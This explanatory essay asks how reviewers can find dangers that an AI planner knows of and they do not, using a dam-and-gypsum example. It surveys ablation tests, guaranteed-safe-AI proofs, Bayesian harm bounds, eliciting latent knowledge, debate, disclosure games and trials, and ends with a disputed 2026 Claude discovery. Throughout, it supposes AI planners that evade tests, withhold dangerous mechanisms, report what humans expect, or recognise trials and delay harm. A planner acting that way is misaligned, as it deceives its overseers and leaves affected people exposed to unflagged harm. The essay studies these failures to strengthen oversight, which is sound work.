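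Suppose the plan has three steps: raise the dam, replace the town's leaking pipes, and spread clay over one stretch of the valley wall. If either the dam or the pipe work is left out, the town runs short of water in some of the runs, but leaving out the clay only lowers the plan's cost. Either the planner made a mistake or it had a reason for the clay that the model doesn't contain. An engineer could look for that reason by drilling at that stretch of the wall.

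A harmful side effect may leave no such trace. Raising the dam supplies the town but also floods the gypsum. When the reviewer removes this step, shortages appear, so the step looks useful. A planner that knows about the gypsum but was never asked to protect the lake has no reason to add the clay, so its plan could be identical to that of a planner that doesn't know about the gypsum. The test can detect only knowledge that the planner used, so it would miss this danger.

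The test also raises false alarms. If the town has two pumps and either could supply it alone, removing one changes nothing, but removing both cuts off the water. Testing steps in pairs would catch this, but a plan with 20 steps has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes. Other steps may serve harmless purposes that the model leaves out, such as providing a footpath along the shore. A planner that expects the test could also evade it by combining the clay with something the model rewards in one step. Reviewers therefore have reason to ask about any step with no modelled benefit, but little reason to trust a plan more because it has no such steps.

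### Rival models written by an AI

A reviewer can also ask the planner, or a second AI system, to write models with different structures. An AI might write hundreds in the time a panel of experts takes to discuss three surprises.

Reviewers can use past records to test models whose mechanisms are already active. If the reservoir's bed leaks half a million cubic metres a month, and the engineers' monthly figure for unexplained losses has a standard error of one million, five years of records will typically raise the odds of a leak about 1,800-fold. This assumes that the engineers measure evaporation separately, so that the leak can't be mistaken for it. Reviewers can't use the same records to test a model with gypsum in the upper wall, because that mechanism is still dormant.

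The engineers could still learn of the gypsum from such a model, but they may have to find it among many false suggestions. If an AI lists 500 dormant mechanisms, only one of which is real, and the town can afford to investigate ten, choosing ten at random gives a 2% chance of finding the real one. Ranking them by plausibility should improve the odds, though experts dismissed the reactions behind the ozone hole as implausible.

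A planner can hide the gypsum by leaving it off the list. A second AI might include it, unless it learned from the same material and has the same gap.

### Proving that a plan is safe

Some researchers hope that AI will help build much better models and that proofs can then replace samples of runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it won't. Such a proof can cover every future the model can produce, including rare ones that 10,000 runs would miss, but it can't cover futures that the model is unable to produce.

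Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model from level 0 to level 5, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the AI system's training |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings people can't inspect |
| 2 | A learned range of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes specific human-made models seriously |
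| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The check at level 2 covers mechanisms that people have already proposed. At level 3, experts who audit an AI-written model might learn about the gypsum by reading it, an advantage over a simulator they can't inspect. If the AI left the gypsum out, they would have to notice that something was missing. This problem remains even at level 4. The laws of physics imply that gypsum dissolves in water, but not that this valley wall contains any. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the general point using the example of a toxic molecule, whose effect depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics alone.

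Their definition requires the world model to include all potential future effects that matter to the specification, and to overestimate them where feasible. A model that omitted the gypsum would violate this requirement, but the verifier could not detect the violation, and the proof would still succeed.

They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each of n steps, a plan that the verifier has proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

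(1 − ε)^n

If the model has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance, ε, of being wrong at each monthly step, the chance that it is right at all 360 steps is about 70%. But somebody has to supply ε, and records from below the present waterline can't be used to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong above it.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a good answer to the claim that such models can't exist, but it doesn't show that the reviewer will have one. The difficulty here arises when the planner predicts much better than its reviewer.

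Finally, they point out that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to criticise, but an omission is harder to criticise because it doesn't appear among them.

The more recent *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build a simplified version of it that a verifier can analyse. Such an agent would still have no evidence of the gypsum until the water reached it. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in a system's observations, memory or evaluation can also lead to unsafe decisions.

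### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

The verifier needs a way to calculate a plan's risk when the correct theory of the world is unknown. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) introduce their answer in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* by imagining a committee of equally wise people. Each member has a different theory that fits the data, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which one. Averaging their risk estimates fails if the member who is right is in the minority, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

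Taking the highest estimate from every conceivable theory would block almost any action, so they keep only theories that are plausible enough. They rank the theories by their current probability. A theory stays if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The highest risk that any remaining theory assigns to the action is then an upper limit on the true risk. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, this limit holds at all times, provided that

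α < δ × (starting probability of the true theory)

For example, the engineers might give a 90% probability to a sound reservoir, 8% to a leaking bed and 2% to gypsum in the wall. The first two theories imply a 1% risk that the raised lake will fail, and the gypsum theory implies a 90% risk. The weighted average is 2.8%, so a town that accepts risks of up to 5% would build the dam. If the wall does contain gypsum and the town wants the limit to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.001. All three theories then stay on the list, the limit is 90%, and the town doesn't build.

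This method has an advantage for dormant mechanisms. Years of ordinary records can't lower the probability of gypsum relative to a sound reservoir, so those records give the engineers no reason to drop the gypsum while the sound reservoir remains plausible. An easier-to-use version of the result assumes that the data are independent and that the theories all predict different observations, but a dormant mechanism can violate the second assumption.

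But the guarantee assumes that the true theory is among those considered. If nobody lists gypsum, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the town calculates a risk of only 1%. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption and suggest that future bounds might use partial explanations of what could go wrong, instead of requiring one complete and correct theory. "Something in the upper wall gives way when it gets wet" might be enough, and an engineer could write that without knowing any chemistry, though someone would still have to think of the wall as a possible problem.

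The paper's experiment tests the method when the assumption holds. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden rule determines which features earn a reward, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely at the start, and the true one is always among them. The safeguard blocked nearly every action when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent died often. Choosing how cautious to be is therefore hard even with a complete list of possible rules.

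Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate. The same danger arises whenever an optimiser searches for high scores in a learned model.

### Asking about the outcome

If the planner knows about the gypsum and would answer honestly, the reviewer can ask, "Will the lake still hold water in twenty years?" The question doesn't have to mention gypsum, or even geology, because the answer depends on the gypsum whether or not the engineers have heard of it. The reviewer can therefore detect an unknown unknown this way, provided that it harms something they have thought to ask about. A question about the lake wouldn't reveal that the river below the dam will run dry.

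It is hard to train an AI system to give honest answers when nobody can check them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must have worked out what happened to the diamond or the camera, even though people watching the video would notice nothing.

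Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a component that uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions. Developers would train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

- The direct translator converts the system's own understanding into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

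The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when people would be fooled. If the diamond is stolen through tampering that people can't see, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

In the reservoir example, a human simulator would tell the engineers that the lake will hold, because that is what they would conclude from the plan and 10,000 clean runs. Its answer would sound like independent confirmation but add no information beyond the simulation results. Training the reporter on old dams that failed for unforeseen reasons might help, because a reporter that repeated what the engineers believed at the time would get those cases wrong. But Christiano and colleagues argue that none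 of the richer sets of training data they considered solves the problem in the worst case.

A planner might also think in terms that people don't use. Christiano and colleagues describe a system that records what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault or in a robber's bag. Translating this record into human terms is easy because the system only has to look up the diamond's position. It could be much harder to translate a mechanism that people have no name for. But the reviewer may not need a translation, since learning that the lake will drain is reason enough to stop the project.

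Researchers have had some success recovering knowledge that a model doesn't express. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could still usually recover the correct answer, especially from the middle layers. This is encouraging for a silent planner, because the method doesn't depend on what the planner writes. But the researchers had created the errors and knew the correct answers, so they could check whether the classifier worked. Engineers who have never heard of the gypsum can't check a classifier's answer about it in the same way.

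### Letting two AI systems debate

A reviewer could have two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions instead of relying on one planner's honesty. If the planner doesn't disclose the gypsum, its opponent can win the argument by telling the engineers where to drill for it. The gypsum then stays hidden only if neither system knows about it or both keep silent.

Debate works well when an argument depends on one fact that the reviewer can check. In a long argument, the mistake may be too hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated-arguments problem. One debater splits a claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which.

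For example, a debater who claims that 91 is prime might split the claim into two parts, that no number from 2 to 5 divides it and that no number from 6 to 9 does. The opponent can easily refute the second part, because 7 × 13 = 91. If the number is hundreds of digits long, a quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing what divides it. The opponent then knows that one of the smaller claims is false but can't say which, and loses if the rules require them to identify it.

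In the protocol proposed in 2025, the opponent instead estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true. If one of 100 claims is false and the opponent can't tell which, they can give each a probability of 99%. The dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false either, so they can't exploit these estimates, and the opponent no longer has to do the impossible task of finding the false claim to avoid losing.

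This theoretical result concerns false arguments that someone has put forward. It would help reviewers catch a false claim about the valley wall that the planner had buried in a thousand pages of geology. But if neither debater mentions the upper wall, there is no argument about it to judge.

### What a reviewer can learn from silence

Reviewers may learn something even from a planner's silence. Economists study this with disclosure games, in which a seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it to a buyer. The seller may be vague but can't lie. If quality can be low, medium or high, a seller with a high-quality product will prove it. Buyers then know that a seller who offers no proof doesn't have the best product, so a seller with a medium-quality product gains by proving that too. Economists call this process unravelling. It ends with only the sellers with low-quality products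 staying silent, and buyers know that silence means low quality.

*Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) shows that unravelling can fail if the buyer doesn't know that some feature of the product exists, because the buyer then can't wonder why the seller hasn't mentioned it.

Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, give a numerical example in which a product has a quality of 2 or 3 and may have a special feature, which benefits the buyer only if the quality is 3. A buyer who has never heard of the feature values the product as if the feature were absent. The seller earns $4 per unit. The table assumes that the buyer learns the quality in every case.

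| Product with the feature | If the seller mentions the feature | If the seller doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 2 | Buyer takes 1 unit, seller earns $4, buyer's payoff is 14 | Buyer takes 2 units, seller earns $8, buyer's payoff is 8 |
| Quality 3 | Buyer takes 4 units, seller earns $16, buyer's payoff is 20 | Buyer takes 3 units, seller earns $12, buyer's payoff is 14 |

The seller therefore mentions the feature when it is good news and hides it when it is bad news. An AI planner rewarded for getting its plans approved would have the same incentive, and would mention a mechanism unknown to reviewers only if it made the plan look better.

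The experimental evidence is less clear than the theory. Participants played 15 rounds involving only quality. In the sixteenth round, either both players or only the seller learned of the feature. In a later version of the paper, Li and Schipper (2025) report results consistent with the theory, but a closer look showed that these arose because some sellers naively mentioned the feature, which confused the buyers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people exploit a buyer's ignorance by staying silent.

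Incentives can also favour disclosure. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) analyses a client who hires a contractor without having thought of every cost the contractor might have. If the client has overlooked only very high costs, contractors with those costs will disclose them, because otherwise they won't get a contract they can accept. If the client has overlooked only very low costs, no contractor will mention them, since this would make all contractors look worse.

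A reviewer might therefore reward the planner for revealing dangers rather than for getting its plans approved. Francetich and Schipper describe several such schemes. In one, by Piermont (2024), an expert can reveal new aspects of a decision over several rounds, and the decision-maker can propose a new contract after each. In another, by Herweg and Schmidt (2020), a neutral arbitrator handles design flaws, so the client doesn't have to describe them in advance. That scheme works only if people can verify a flaw afterwards, and Francetich and Schipper note that the parties often disagree about this in practice. The town could pay for a warning about gypsum once a drill core confirmed it, but it would be much harder to fairly reward a warning about harm fifty years from now.

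Unlike the buyer in the theory, real reviewers can also suspect that they are missing something without knowing what it is. They can ask the planner whether it knows anything else that would change their decision. A planner that is willing to withhold information but not to lie would then have to mention the gypsum. If the planner is willing to lie, the reviewer still has to tell honest answers from convincing false ones.

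### Trying the plan on a small scale

If no AI system or person knows about the mechanism, questioning can't reveal it, but a physical trial might. Gypsum affects the real valley, unlike the simulation, even if nobody knows about it. Before the town raised the dam, engineers could soak samples from the upper wall in water for several months. Once the dam was finished, they could fill the lake one metre at a time and measure how much water it lost at each level.

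A trial can miss a mechanism that takes effect only beyond the conditions tested. If the gypsum begins three metres above the present waterline, a trial that raises the water by two metres will not reach it. A trial can also miss harms that depend on scale. No trial of CFCs in a single city could have revealed the ozone hole, which needed chlorine to build up throughout the stratosphere.

Delay is a separate problem. Suppose the channel in the gypsum drains 10,000 cubic metres a month at first, and the loss doubles every year. If the engineers can detect only losses above half a million cubic metres a month, they would notice the leak after nearly six years. After twelve years, the lake would be losing about 41 million cubic metres a month. In this example, watching the lake for longer gives the town several years to lower the water, but a mechanism that acts suddenly might give no such warning.

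Reviewers also learn less from trials if the world changes in response to the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. It might not keep that record if other drivers got used to such cars and started driving more aggressively around them. The researchers also warn that an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Similarly, a planner that knew how long the trial would last could choose a plan whose harm appears afterwards.

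### How far current AI systems fit the premise

This matters most if AI systems understand mechanisms that their reviewers don't. A disputed discovery in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to find out what an AI system knows and where it learned it.

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced on 23 September that Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says this kind of analysis could take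 an experienced scientist weeks or months.

The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. But nobody has established what the new system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic bases its claim to novelty on linking the enzyme with the pattern.

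Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he told reporters he and his colleagues had studied the system for four years and had made the same link more than a year earlier. They had not published it, but they had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre fears that these findings helped train later versions. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV reports no established evidence that the company used his work.

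Even on Anthropic's account, the agents found a clue to a mechanism that neither they nor anyone else yet understands. They described the clue in terms that biologists could check in the DNA. The case is therefore not an example of an AI system that understands a danger beyond human comprehension. It also doesn't show that such systems are impossible or far off, because the agents were asked to find interesting enzymes, not to predict the consequences of a plan.

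A stress test can become unreliable well before an AI system has more knowledge than every human expert, because the planner only needs more knowledge than the people who review its plan. If Mestre is right, a few specialists in Copenhagen knew about the pattern before Anthropic's announcement, but a reviewer who relied on published research would not have. Similarly, a language model trained on thousands of geological surveys may already have information about gypsum that a town council and its water engineers lack.

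The dispute also suggests that reviewers will struggle to tell which of the three cases they are in. Anthropic published its result and answered questions about it, yet outsiders still can't settle whether Claude worked out the link from the DNA or had learned of it from Mestre's team. Reviewers of a plan would have a harder task, because they would need to find out what the planner knew about a danger that nobody had mentioned.
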